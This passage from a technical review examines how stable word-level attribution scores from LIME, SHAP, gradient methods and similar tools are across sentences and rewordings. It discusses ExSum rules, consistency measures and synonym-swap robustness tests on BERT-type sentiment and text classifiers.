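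With LIME, an adjective with average values would score between about 0.33 and 0.55 in most of its five texts. For adjectives, ABELE has the lowest standard deviation but the highest ratio of standard deviation to mean. By that ratio, XPROB is the most stable method and LIME is second, up from third by standard deviation alone. These ratios divide one average by another, so they only approximate the typical ratio within a set. For nouns, the ratios are between 0.9 and 1.6, but they mean little because the scores are so close to zero.

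Cai and colleagues prefer the measure in the last column, which pairs the adjective's and noun's scores in each text and averages the cosine similarity between the pairs in a set. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the scores, so ABELE comes second on this measure. The averages, 0.78 to 0.89, are lower than expected from the other columns. In a typical pair, such as 0.441 and 0.043, the adjective's score is much larger than the noun's, so the similarity between two typical pairs should be close to 1. The lower averages suggest that the adjective's score came close to zero or changed sign in some texts.

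None of the templates contains a negation or a second opinion, so much of this variation probably comes from the methods. Cai and colleagues attribute LIME's instability to the small number of altered copies that a very short text allows. They also suspect that the extra words in the longer templates distort the scale of the surrogate's coefficients. LIME's ratio could therefore be below 0.25 for ordinary reviews, which allow more altered copies, though they also contain more varied contexts.

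The choice of words also removes some variation that does come from the classifier. Cai and colleagues picked nouns that the classifier gave a probability near 0.5 when they appeared alone. Elsewhere in the paper, the same classifier gives "the desserts were very good" a 91% probability of being positive, but "the rooms were very good" only 56%. "Rooms" was rare in the training data and occurred about twice as often in negative reviews as in positive ones. Changing the noun lowers the classifier's output by about 2.1 logits. An additive classifier could produce this gap by giving "rooms" a negative weight, but even that would change the score of "good" on the probability scale.

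*Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2024) reports the template test again. The figures are the same except for a difference of 0.001 in one deviation, so this is not an independent measurement. The paper also trains a BERT classifier on Yelp but does not run the test on it. LIME's surrogate fits BERT less well than the LSTM network, accounting for 51% of the variance in BERT's outputs on the altered texts, compared with 76% for the LSTM. LIME's scores might therefore vary more for BERT, but the LSTM results are not enough to estimate by how much.

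### ExSum's rules and how to judge them

Real reviews differ from one another far more than five templates do. Zhou and colleagues, whose "memorable" example appeared at the beginning, designed ExSum (short for "explanation summary") to test general statements about scores on such texts. An ExSum rule has two parts, a condition that selects words and a range in which their scores should fall. Three numbers describe its quality:

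- coverage = Pr[the condition selects a random word];
- validity = Pr[the score lies in the range, given that the condition selects the word];
- sharpness = 1 − Pr[the score of a random word lies in the range].

To draw a random word, one picks a random sentence and then a random word in it, so each sentence counts equally, whatever its length. If the range differs between words, the sharpness is an average over the selected words.

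Sharpness penalizes uninformative statements. For example, a rule that puts every score between −1 and 1 has a validity of 100% but a sharpness of 0. Subtracting the sharpness from 100% gives the validity the same range would have for words picked at random.

At its threshold of 0.48, the "memorable" rule has a validity of 3.1%, a coverage of 1.6% and a sharpness of 99.8%. Lowering the threshold to −0.01 raises validity to 90% but reduces sharpness to 28.6%, which means that 71.4% of all words pass.

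Selection partly explains the low validity at 0.48. Only 0.2% of all words score 0.48 or more, and "memorable" was noticed because it had the highest score in its sentence. A word selected for an extreme score will usually score lower in other sentences, even if context has only a moderate effect. People make the same kind of selection when they read a heatmap and remember the brightest word.

The RoBERTa classifier is 95.6% accurate on SST-2. Zhou and colleagues divided all SHAP scores in the test set by the same number, so that the largest has an absolute value of 1. This rescaling therefore cannot make a word's score vary across sentences.

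### Conclusions from 1, 10 and 30 sentences

Zhou and colleagues simulated three kinds of reader to find out how many explanations someone has to read before their conclusions hold for other sentences. The first expects each word's score to stay within 0.03 of the values seen so far. The second pools the scores of all clearly positive words, or of all stop words, and uses the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The third starts with a belief, such as that more positive words score higher, and adjusts it to fit the examples.

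In each cell below, the first number is the validity on 1,910 other sentences, and the second is the validity the same ranges would have for random words. All figures are percentages, averaged over five random selections of sentences.

| Reader | 1 sentence | 10 sentences | 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately | 41 / 32 | 68 / 52 | 78 / 61 |
| Positive words pooled | 45 / 44 | 75 / 68 | 82 / 74 |
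| Stop words pooled | 73 / 67 | 84 / 75 | 86 / 76 |
| Positive words, from a belief | 63 / 43 | 71 / 48 | 66 / 44 |
| Stop words, from a belief | 58 / 47 | 56 / 44 | 57 / 45 |

The first row comes closest to measuring whether a word keeps its score. After 30 sentences, knowing which word it is raises the validity from 61% to 78%. The word's identity clearly matters, but the ranges hold this often only when they are wide. Validity rises with more sentences partly because common words collect more values, which widens their ranges. This reader also ends up with more than 500 rules, which still cover only 51% of the words in new sentences. Words of similar meaning can have very different ranges, so the rules don't give a description that a person could use.

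Pooling does not help much. With one sentence, the pooled range for positive words is no better than chance, and its validity varies between selections with a standard deviation of 32 points. The readers with a prior belief do well relative to chance on positive words, but they are wrong about a third of the time, and more examples don't help. The margin over chance is only a rough guide, because it shrinks to zero as a range becomes very narrow or very wide.

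Zhou and colleagues also tried choosing the sentences with submodular pick, a procedure from the LIME paper that looks for a varied set of explanations. With 30 sentences, it raised the coverage of the word-by-word rules from 51% to 57% but lowered their validity from 78% to 73%. A varied selection repeats common words less often, so it gives less information about how their scores vary.

### A summary in nine rules

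Zhou and colleagues did better with more data and about three hours of work. They wrote nine rules for the same classifier, using 300 sentences and aiming for a validity of about 90%. If several rules apply to a word, one takes precedence.

| Words | Share of all words | Range | Validity | Random word in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negations | 1.2% | −1 to 0.002 | 90% | 35% |
| Strongly negative adjectives | 3.2% | −1 to −0.06 | 92% | 17% |
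| Strongly positive words | 5.1% | 0.01 to 1 | 92% | 60% |
| Other strongly negative words | 1.2% | −1 to −0.01 | 90% | 29% |
| Names of people | 2.4% | −0.06 to 0.10 | 91% | 72% |
| Stop words | 47.5% | −0.07 to 0.12 on average | 91% | 77% |
| Other words without sentiment | 17.1% | −0.15 to 0.15 | 90% | 84% |
| Weakly positive words | 15.4% | −0.11 to 1 | 91% | 89% |
| Weakly negative words | 5.7% | −1 to 0.05 | 92% | 69% |

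On the 1,910 held-out sentences, the rules together have a validity of 89%, and random words would fall in the same ranges 74% of the time. Zhou and colleagues call this a crude understanding, but the rules cover every word, and nine rules are much easier to understand than 500.

Some words' scores are fairly stable in sign. Strongly negative adjectives score below −0.06 in about nine of ten cases, compared with one in six words overall, so this classifier usually treats them as evidence against the film, regardless of the rest of the sentence. These figures don't show whether the size of the score is stable, since any score from −0.06 to −1 counts.

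Strongly positive words look less distinctive, because 60% of all words score above 0.01. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the classifier treats negative words as stronger evidence than positive ones. The masks that SHAP uses may contribute to the difference. Stop words tend to have slightly positive scores, which Zhou and colleagues explain by the fact that replacing them with masks makes the sentence ungrammatical and the prediction more negative. If masking raises the scores of many neutral words in this way, a positive score is weaker evidence that the classifier treats a word as praise.

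Stop words make up almost half of the text, and they can outscore words with a strong sentiment. A stop word at the top of its average range scores 0.12, while a strongly positive word can score 0.01 and still follow its rule. Words with almost no sentiment of their own can have even larger scores, positive or negative. In "They felt like the same movie to me", the word "same" has a dictionary sentiment of only 0.028, so a list of sentiment words would miss it, but SHAP gives it a highly negative score of −0.82.

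These rules describe classes of words, so their ranges mix variation between words, such as any difference between "superb" and "charming", with variation in each word's score across sentences. Zhou and colleagues separate the two more cleanly in a second case study, though it isn't about sentiment. They used LIME to explain a BERT model that decides whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. They averaged each word's score over 500 question pairs and gave the word a range around that average. Validity was 90.8% on the pairs used to set the ranges. On about 40,000 other pairs it fell to 84.4%, compared with 70.6% for random words, and the ranges covered only 82.3% of the words.

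Eleven handwritten rules reached a validity of 90.0% with full coverage and almost the same sharpness. Some use the context directly. Under one, for example, a word that occurs in both questions should score about the same in each. Zhou and colleagues expect word averages to do badly on this task because a word's importance depends on whether the other question contains it. Sentiment depends less on such matches, so the gap between the rules and word averages might be smaller on SST-2, but they did not run the same baseline there.

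### Consistency measures for whole datasets

ExSum requires a person to write the rules. Other researchers have tried to measure the consistency of explanations across a dataset with a single number.

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, start from the idea that a classifier should get similar explanations for texts that it processes in a similar way. Their dataset consistency measure works as follows:

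1. Take pairs of texts from the test set, namely the 2,000 pairs with the most words in common and 2,000 of the remaining pairs.
2. For each pair, measure the distance between the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally for each text.
3. Measure the distance between the two lists of attribution scores, using the same class for both.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two distances over all pairs.

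A value near 1 means that explanations differ most where the network's activations differ most. Comparing activations instead of predictions avoids treating two texts as alike just because they get the same label.

Atanasova and colleagues tested BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network on movie reviews, tweets and a dataset of logical relations between sentences. They found low to moderate correlations. LIME and the gradient methods were somewhat consistent, and the gradient methods did better when they combined each word's gradients into one score using the norm rather than the mean.

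A low correlation may mean that the method produces poor scores or that the averaged activations poorly summarize how the network reaches its prediction, but it does not show which. The measure also does not track individual words, because it subtracts one list of scores from another position by position. "Great film" and "a great film" can therefore look different even if "great" has the same score in both.

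The companion measure, rationale consistency, keeps the text fixed and compares networks of the same design, some trained from different random seeds and others untrained with random weights. It again correlates differences in activations with differences in scores. No method was best in every case. LIME could do well for BERT, the gradient methods also had high values, and occlusion was best for the LSTM. Including untrained networks makes the test easier in one respect, because a method could get a positive correlation merely by producing different scores for trained and untrained networks.

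### The Explanation Stability Score

Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, propose a simpler number, the Explanation Stability Score (ESS). They take pairs of texts with the same label, compute the cosine similarity between the two lists of SHAP scores, and average over all N pairs:

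ESS = (1/N) Σ cos(a(x₁), a(x₂)).

| Test set | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.110 | 0.200 | 0.006 |
| IMDB | 0.149 | 0.189 | 0.012 |

Sakib and colleagues interpret cosine similarities near 1 as stable reasoning and those near 0 as inconsistent explanations. By that standard, all three classifiers do badly. But cosine similarity requires entries in the same position in each list to correspond. The method pads the texts before comparing the lists, and neither the formula nor the published algorithm includes a step that matches words, so it appears to compare scores by position.

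The choice makes a large difference, as two invented pairs of positive reviews show.

| Reviews and scores | Cosine by position | Cosine by word |
|---|---|---|
| "great film" (0.8, 0) and "a great film" (0, 0.8, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| "great film" (0.8, 0) and "superb soup" (0.8, 0) | 1 | 0 |

In the first pair, "great" keeps the same score but moves by one place, so comparing scores by position shows no similarity. In the second pair, the reviews share no words, yet comparing scores by position shows perfect agreement.

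Comparing scores by position can also give a cosine of 0.11 when the scores are unrelated. If each score is an independent draw with mean m and standard deviation s, the expected cosine between two long texts of the same length is about m²/(m² + s²). This equals 0.11 when the mean is 0.35 times the standard deviation, so a slight tendency for all words to score on the same side of zero would be enough.

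Matching by word would not fix the measure. Two random movie reviews mostly share words such as "the" and "of", while the words with high scores occur in only one of them. The cosine would then be low even if every word had the same score in every review. An ESS of 0.11 is therefore compatible with perfectly stable word scores under one reading and with random scores under the other, so it does not establish how much a word's scores vary across contexts.

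Reviews that share a label may also be only loosely similar, since one positive review may praise the acting and another the photography. Sakib and colleagues repeat the calculation after replacing words with synonyms at a probability of 20%, and BERT's ESS on SST-2 falls from 0.110 to 0.095. This fall does not measure how stable a word's scores are under rewording, because the calculation compares the altered reviews with one another rather than with their originals.

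The SHAP scores themselves may be poor. Masking the five words with the largest scores lowered BERT's probability by only 0.02 on SST-2, and RoBERTa's by 0.0025. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem*, removing LIME's top words from sentences in the same dataset lowered an ordinary classifier's probability by about 0.52. Sakib and colleagues allowed SHAP only 100 evaluations per text, so sampling noise may explain part of the gap. They acknowledge that noise from the explanation method carries over into the ESS.

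### How much of the variation is systematic?

A word's score can vary widely and still be predictable. If "good" always scored 2 except after "not", where it scored −1, a reader could learn the pattern from a few examples. Ideally, researchers would split the variance of each word's scores into a part explained by known features of the sentence and a remainder. Existing studies examine some of these features one at a time.

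One source of variation in a word's scores is the class being explained, which is easy to control. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) examines BERT-type classifiers on legal texts. The total attribution per text varied much more between datasets and models than the predicted probabilities did. For two of the classifiers, the average attribution also differed clearly between texts they labeled correctly and texts they got wrong. The paper attributes the sign to the calculation, in which the gradient reverses direction between correct and incorrect examples. Explaining the same class for every text removes some of this apparent instability.

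Part of speech also explains some of the differences between scores. In the template test, LIME's scores for adjectives were about ten times as large as those for nouns, though Cai and colleagues had chosen decisive adjectives and neutral nouns. ExSum could give strongly negative adjectives a narrower range than other strongly negative words. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) finds a related pattern in three language models that were not being used as classifiers. Average attributions for nouns, interjections and other content words spread over a wide range, while those for function words clustered at the low end. Because these are averages for whole categories, they don't show how much one noun's score changes between sentences.

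The evidence on negation covers negating words better than the words they modify. Zhou and colleagues found that "not", "no" and "nothing" almost always had negative scores, regardless of the sentence's label or the sentiment they reversed. As the toy classifier showed, a large change would most likely occur in the word after "not". Yet the nine rules use only a word's sentiment, frequency, part of speech, grammatical role and whether it is a name, so they don't account for a preceding "not" or "hardly", although ExSum's conditions can refer to the entire sentence. Weakly positive and weakly negative words often scored against their usual sentiment, and Zhou and colleagues could not find a pattern in these cases.

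The effect of sentence length is even harder to isolate. Cai and colleagues' templates range from two to six words, but their wording changes along with their length. In a master's thesis, Loncour (2025) used synthetic texts and found that length and coherence affect the stability of explanations. Texts without any word typical of one class had unstable explanations. However, Loncour compared retrained models, and a word's score may stay the same after retraining but still change from sentence to sentence.

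### Predicting scores from the context

If a program can predict a word's score in a new sentence, the score can't be mostly noise. In *PLEX*, Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025) trained such a program to save the time that LIME and SHAP spend on altered copies of each sentence. It takes two embeddings from the classifier's encoder, one for the word and one for the special token that represents the entire text. Both depend on context, so the same word can get different predictions in different sentences. A small network transforms the two embeddings, and the cosine similarity between the results is the predicted score. The program was trained on LIME or SHAP scores for about 400 sentences per class.

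The classifiers are versions of BERT and RoBERTa with 110 to 355 million parameters, though Rahulamathavan and colleagues describe them as large language models. The classifiers detect signs of depression, two kinds of fake news, and emotions in tweets.

On the emotion task, PLEX and LIME chose the same top word nearly 80% of the time. With an average of 22 words per text, random choices would agree about 5% of the time. The overlap was 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three. It then rose as the lists grew longer, which Rahulamathavan and colleagues take as a sign that the methods converge on a broader set of important words. But some rise is unavoidable, because two lists that contain every word of a text overlap completely.

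On the depression task, PLEX and SHAP agreed on the sign for more than 75% of the words. Agreement rose to 91% among words with scores of at least 0.01 in absolute value, and to 98% at 0.05 or more. Most disagreements about sign therefore involve words with scores near zero. Removing the words that PLEX ranked highest lowered the classifiers' accuracy about as much as removing those chosen by LIME or SHAP.

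These results make it unlikely that LIME and SHAP scores are mostly random, but they don't show how much of the predictable part comes from context. A word's embedding also identifies the word, so PLEX could get many top words right by learning that "happy" and "scared" matter in a task about emotions. The paper doesn't compare PLEX with a program that knows only the word and always predicts its average score. If that program found the same top word 75% of the time, context would add little, whereas 40% would mean PLEX had learned a good deal about how context changes a score. Rahulamathavan and colleagues report rankings and signs, not how closely the predicted scores match the originals, so their results can't be turned into a share of the variance.

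### Large language models as classifiers

Nearly all of these measurements come from networks far smaller than current language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* applies attribution methods to Llama and Mistral as sentiment classifiers, but it compares the methods' faithfulness. Its evidence on individual words consists of examples, such as a positive review in which its own method selects "engrossing" and "never boring". For readability, the examples show only which tokens are in the top 10% of their text. "Boring" could have very different scores in two reviews and still be in the top 10% of both, or it could drop out of the top 10% because a longer review contains stronger words.

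None of these studies reports the mean and standard deviation of a single word's scores across natural reviews, for either a large language model or BERT. None compares a word's scores with and without a preceding negation, or subtracts the variation due to random sampling. It is unclear how much of the spread would remain on the logit scale.

The first of these gaps would be easy to close for common words and classifiers of RoBERTa's size. Zhou and colleagues computed SHAP scores for 2,210 movie-review sentences, and one could group these scores by word to calculate σ_w, μ_w and the share of positive signs. Rare adjectives would need a larger collection, since "memorable" may occur only a few times in these sentences.

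## Do the scores survive rewordings that leave the prediction unchanged?

Tests of rewording stability compare explanations for texts that differ by only a few words and get nearly the same prediction. When a word's score changes between two such texts, context is less likely to be the reason.

### From small steps to synonyms

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola defined their measure for inputs that consist of numbers. For each input x, they look for the nearby input x′ whose explanation changes most in proportion to its distance from x:

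L(x) = max ‖a(x) − a(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x,

where a(x) is the list of attribution scores. This is a local version of what mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant. If L(x) is 5, moving the input by 0.1 changes the explanation by at most 0.5.

A word can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.1, so tests on text replace whole words. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) keeps the ratio but redefines both distances. The distance between explanations is (1 − r)/2, where r is the Pearson correlation between their scores. The distance between texts comes from a sentence encoder, a network that turns each sentence into a vector. The replacements must leave the predicted class unchanged.

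In one example, "press the delete key" becomes "hit the delete key". The classifier labels both negative, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, but the correlation between their attribution scores is −0.05, so the explanations are 0.525 apart. The texts have a similarity of 0.98, so they are 0.02 apart. The ratio of the two distances is about 26, or 30 when calculated from unrounded values. Small errors in the similarity change this ratio considerably. It would be 21 at a similarity of 0.975 and 35 at 0.985.

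Ivankay and colleagues tested six kinds of classifier on five datasets. Their search, TEA, uses a masked language model to suggest replacements that fit the sentence. For most combinations of classifier and attribution method, its overall estimate of instability was 30% to 150% higher than that of an earlier search. The largest ratio a search finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum, so a method may look stable only because the search was weak.

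But a fluent replacement isn't always a synonym. In a sports headline, TEA changed "week" to "playoffs" and "streak" to "steelers", and the correlation fell to 0.02. "Steelers" is much better evidence for the class "Sports" than "streak", so a faithful explanation should change.

### The test by Yin and colleagues

In their synonym test, Yin and colleagues replace at most four words. The probability of the predicted class may change by at most 0.1 for BERT and 0.2 for a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, which is stricter than requiring the same class. The search works as follows:

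1. Rank the words of the original text by their scores.
2. Starting with the top word, try its synonyms and keep the one that changes the ranking most.
3. Continue down the list until four words have changed or the probability has moved too far.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the original ranking and the final one.

They used 200 test texts per dataset, half from each class, and averaged the results over three training runs. Besides SST-2 and Yelp, they used AGNews, where the classifier separates world news from business news. The table gives the results for BERT, with comprehensiveness first and stability second. Higher is better for both.

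| Method | SST-2 | AGNews | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.37 / 0.85 | 0.25 / 0.84 | 0.27 / 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 / 0.73 | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.42 / 0.79 |
| Occlusion | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.23 / 0.61 | 0.48 / 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.26 / 0.34 | 0.08 / 0.39 | 0.24 / 0.56 |
| LIME | 0.56 / 0.46 | 0.46 / 0.12 | 0.51 / 0.002 |
| Random scores | 0.20 / −0.34 | 0.04 / −0.39 | 0.17 / −0.25 |

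LIME has the highest comprehensiveness on all three datasets and the lowest stability of any real method on two of them. The gradient norm has the highest stability, but its comprehensiveness is much lower.

The two measures can disagree partly because they use different parts of the ranking. Comprehensiveness depends on which words are in the top 10% to 50%, while the Spearman correlation covers every word. Most words in a review have scores near zero, and their order can change without affecting which words matter most. LIME could therefore identify the decisive words correctly in both texts and still get a low stability score.

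High stability doesn't show that a method has found the right words. For the BiLSTM on AGNews, the gradient norm had a stability of 0.81, but its comprehensiveness was 0.061, against 0.062 for random scores. It was no better than chance at finding words whose removal lowers the predicted class's probability. The norm has no sign, so its top words include some that count against the predicted class, which lowers its comprehensiveness.

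Yin and colleagues also measured how much noise they had to add to the embeddings of the top-ranked words to change the prediction. The gradient norm again did better than LIME. But this test favors gradients because they also measure the response to small changes in embeddings, just as removal tests favor masking methods.

### Is LIME really so unstable?

LIME's 0.002 on Yelp is better than chance on this test, although a value near zero usually suggests that two rankings are unrelated. Random scores get −0.25 because the search keeps whichever text gives the most different ranking.

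Yin and colleagues also ran LIME with only 100 to 800 altered copies of each text, compared with 5,000 in the original software. Yelp reviews average about 120 tokens, so the surrogate may have had to estimate more than a hundred coefficients from a few hundred copies. Each synonym the search tries also needs a new LIME run, so the search can select a synonym because random sampling changed the scores, even if the rewording had little effect.

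The results fit this explanation. Texts average 19 tokens in SST-2, 36 in AGNews and 120 in Yelp, and LIME's stability falls in that order, from 0.46 to 0.12 to 0.002 for BERT and from 0.56 to 0.29 to 0.14 for the BiLSTM. Integrated gradients and occlusion don't sample at random, and their stability for BERT rises slightly with text length.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Can We Really Trust Explanations?*, ran a similar test and found LIME the most stable of five methods. They used 500 correctly classified texts per dataset and required only that the predicted class stay the same. The table compares the Spearman correlations for BERT on SST-2. The middle column shows the results for one replaced word when the search starts with the words that affect the prediction most. In the last column, the search takes the words in random order.

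| Method | Yin and colleagues, up to four words | Yang and colleagues, one word | Same, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Gradient × input | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The two studies agree on the order of the other three methods. Yang and colleagues use "vanilla gradient" for gradient × input, while Yin and colleagues use it for the gradient norm, so their different results under that name don't conflict. LIME still scored 0.76 when Yang and colleagues replaced three words, so the number of replaced words can't explain why the studies differ on LIME. Yang and colleagues say only that LIME drew "enough" copies, so the sample size remains the most likely explanation, though neither study tests it directly.

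### Typical rewordings and the worst case

A search for the worst rewording can show that an explanation is fragile, but not how often a normal paraphrase would change it. Someone reading a single explanation is usually more interested in that frequency.

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, come closest to separating the two. They compare LIME's original explanation with one from a rerun on the same text, one after random word swaps, and one after a search for the swaps that damage the explanation most. The search doesn't change the top words or the predicted class. The table gives results for IMDB reviews, with LIME using 4,500 altered copies of the review for each explanation. The first number is the average rank correlation for the top five words, with negative values counted as zero, and the second is the share of those words that stay in the top five.

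| Second explanation | DistilBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun, same text | 0.66 / 83% | 0.52 / 83% | 0.48 / 82% |
| Random swaps | 0.50 / 84% | 0.42 / 80% | 0.48 / 78% |
| Searched swaps | 0.35 / 75% | 0.31 / 72% | 0.24 / 72% |

Random swaps add little to the variation that LIME already shows on an unchanged text. For RoBERTa, the rank correlation is the same with and without them. Swaps found by search change the explanation more, but about three of the top five words, and often four, still stay in the top five. These figures support Burger and colleagues' argument that earlier work with 500 copies greatly overstated LIME's instability.

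On tweets of about eleven words, random swaps displaced DistilBERT's top two words nearly as often as searched swaps did. The share of those words that stayed in place fell from 89% to 72% with random swaps and to 71% with searched ones. But even random swaps are a harsher test than a careful paraphrase would be, because they could replace the top words themselves, which is likely in such a short text, and they made sentences awkward. On the IMDB reviews, they raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, from 33 to 71.

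In some cases, a word's rank still changes a lot. In a description of a patient's symptoms, replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved "joint" from third place to eleventh, although the word and the predicted disease stayed the same. In a tweet that already contained "thinking", replacing "think" with "thinking" moved "thinking" from fifth place to first. This second change has a harmless explanation, because LIME gives repeated words a single score, which here covers two occurrences instead of one.

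Integrated gradients scores have no sampling noise, but they too can change a great deal when a sentence is reworded. In *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a RoBERTa classifier and 872 sentences from SST-2. They counted a change as large if the predicted class stayed the same and the cosine similarity between the explanations before and after rewording fell below a threshold.

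| Kind of edit | Sentences with a large change | Words changed on average |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 86% | 1.8 |
| Synonym | 67% | 1.6 |
| Different inflection, such as another tense | 39.5% | 2.0 |
| Deletion of low-scored words | 32% | 3.0 |

The misspellings replace the highest-scored word. The tokenizer usually splits a misspelled word into unfamiliar pieces, so we should expect the word to lose its score. The deletions are more informative because they leave the important words in place. Deleting only the lowest-scored word caused a large change in 7% of sentences, compared with 32% for a search that could delete several words. The high rates in the table therefore don't apply to an arbitrary small edit.

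A more recent test changes the grammar instead of the vocabulary. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) rewrites active sentences in the passive voice, matches the corresponding tokens, and computes the Spearman correlation between their scores. Its attribution method combines the paths of attention through the network, the curvature of the output, and the effect of masking each token. The correlation was 0.91 for the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-3 Medium on questions about short stories. Removing parts of the method lowered the correlation to between 0.54 and 0.72.

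This test is closer to ordinary paraphrase, since it involves no search for the worst version. But its scores explain one token that a language model generates, not a sentiment label. The test also doesn't appear to check that the model predicts the same token for both versions, which is necessary for measuring stability under rewording. The 0.91 is therefore not comparable with the 0.85 that Yin and colleagues found for the gradient norm after a worst-case search.

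### Does the similarity measure exaggerate the change?

In tests by Yang and colleagues with BERT on SST-2, a single replacement changed the LIME rank of 80% of the words. The rank correlation was still 0.80, and on average 3.9 of the top five words stayed in the top five. The scores can therefore look stable or unstable depending on the measure.

*The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024) gives the example of a patient who complains of heartburn. The rewording changes "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". These are LIME's top six words before and after:

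| Rank | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | heartburn | heartburn |
| 2 | eat | choking |
| 3 | vomit | puked |
| 4 | choking | eat |
| 5 | feel | like |
| 6 | lot | pain |

Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, use several measures to compare these explanations. The similarity is 0.72 by Jaccard overlap, 0.50 by a Spearman measure and 0.10 by a measure they call Kendall's tau. The formula for the last measure, as printed, counts the positions where the two lists have different words, so a single word that moves up can put many others out of place.

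They also use rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) × (number of words shared by the two top-d lists)/d.

With p = 0.5, overlap in the top word has a weight of 0.5, overlap in the top two has 0.25, overlap in the top three has 0.125, and so on. In the heartburn example, the lists share the top word, one of the top two, one of the top three and three of the top four. The sum begins 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1/2 + 0.125 × 1/3 + 0.0625 × 3/4 and comes to 0.75.

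The 2025 experiments use DistilBERT on short tweets and on descriptions of symptoms. (The same experiments on IMDB would have taken about 125 days of computing.) For each measure, a search tries to reduce the similarity to a set threshold. Burger and colleagues then score the successful rewordings again, this time giving partial credit when a word's synonym takes its place in the explanation. These are the success rates at a threshold of 0.5, before and after the correction:

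| Measure | Tweets | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | 88% → 0% | 98% → 8% |
| Spearman measure | 83% → 2% | 92% → 0% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 40% → 40% | 24% → 24% |
| "Kendall's tau" | 100% → 86% | 100% → 96% |

By the first two measures, nearly all of the apparent instability disappears. Without the correction, an explanation counts as less similar when "vomit" becomes "puked", even if the new word has the same score. However, the correction may be too generous. It measures the similarity of two words by their embeddings, and Burger and colleagues acknowledge that even "good" and "frog" would probably get some credit. They also rescored existing rewordings instead of searching for new ones, and a search aimed at the corrected measure might succeed more often.

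The rank-biased overlap rates for unchanged predictions are the best evidence that the word scores really change. If the top word stays the same, the overlap can't fall below about 0.69 (Σ 0.5^d/d = ln 2). It fell below 0.5 in 40% of the tweets and 24% of the symptom descriptions, so a different word must have taken first place in those cases. LIME's sampling noise may account for some of them.

### When the classifier changes its reasons

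Yin and colleagues concede that low stability may come from the model as well as from the attribution method. The earlier example of a classifier that uses only a review's first word was an extreme case of instability caused by the model. In less extreme cases, the attribution method also affects how much the scores change.

Suppose a classifier's logit equals the strength of the strongest word in the text, with strengths of 2.1 for "superb", 2.0 for "great", 1.9 for "excellent" and 0 for everything else. Replacing "superb" with "excellent" in "superb script, great cast" lowers the logit from 2.1 to 2.0 and the probability from 0.89 to 0.88. The scores change as follows:

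| Method | "superb" / "great" in the original | "excellent" / "great" after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2.1 / 0 | 0 / 2.0 |
| Shapley | 1.1 / 1.0 | 0.95 / 1.05 |
| Deletion | 0.1 / 0 | 0 / 0.1 |

Gradient × input shifts all the attribution from one word to the other. Both results are correct by the method's definition, because only the strongest word affects the output. Shapley values barely change because they average over cases in which one of the words is missing.

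This objection doesn't apply to variation between reruns, which researchers can subtract first. It is also less plausible when ordinary paraphrases change the scores of most texts, since the basis for the classifier's prediction would have to change in most of them. Researchers can check this directly by deleting the same shared words from both texts. If the deletions have about the same effect in both but an attribution method's scores differ greatly, the method is exaggerating the difference. In the example above, deleting "great" lowers the logit by 0 in one text and 0.1 in the other, while its gradient × input score rises from 0 to 2.0.

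Comparing several methods on the same pairs of texts would help too. Yin and colleagues search for a separate rewording for each method, so their table can't show whether integrated gradients would have been stable on the texts that changed LIME's ranking.

Even if the classifier causes the instability, the result matters to anyone who wants to generalise from an explanation, because a word has no stable importance if its attribution score drops to zero when a neighbouring adjective changes.

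### Remedies and their costs

Averaging explanations over small random changes to the embeddings can make them more stable. For gradient × input on BERT, Yang and colleagues found that this smoothing raised the rank correlation after one replacement from 0.48 to 0.55 on SST-2 and from 0.79 to 0.82 on IMDB. Each noisy copy requires a separate gradient, and adding more copies eventually stopped helping. For integrated gradients, the share of words that changed rank differed by only about one percentage point between 50 and 250 points on the path.

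Instead of using the gradient, Yin and colleagues propose moving the word embeddings in 50 small steps that lower the classifier's confidence, then scoring each word by how far its embedding has moved. On BERT this raised stability from 0.850 to 0.853 on SST-2 and from 0.80 to 0.83 on Yelp, a small improvement that requires about 50 times as many gradients. They also tried scores based on guaranteed bounds on the classifier's output. The bounds could not be computed for BERT, and for the BiLSTM on SST-2 they gave a stability of 0.692, the same as plain gradient × input.

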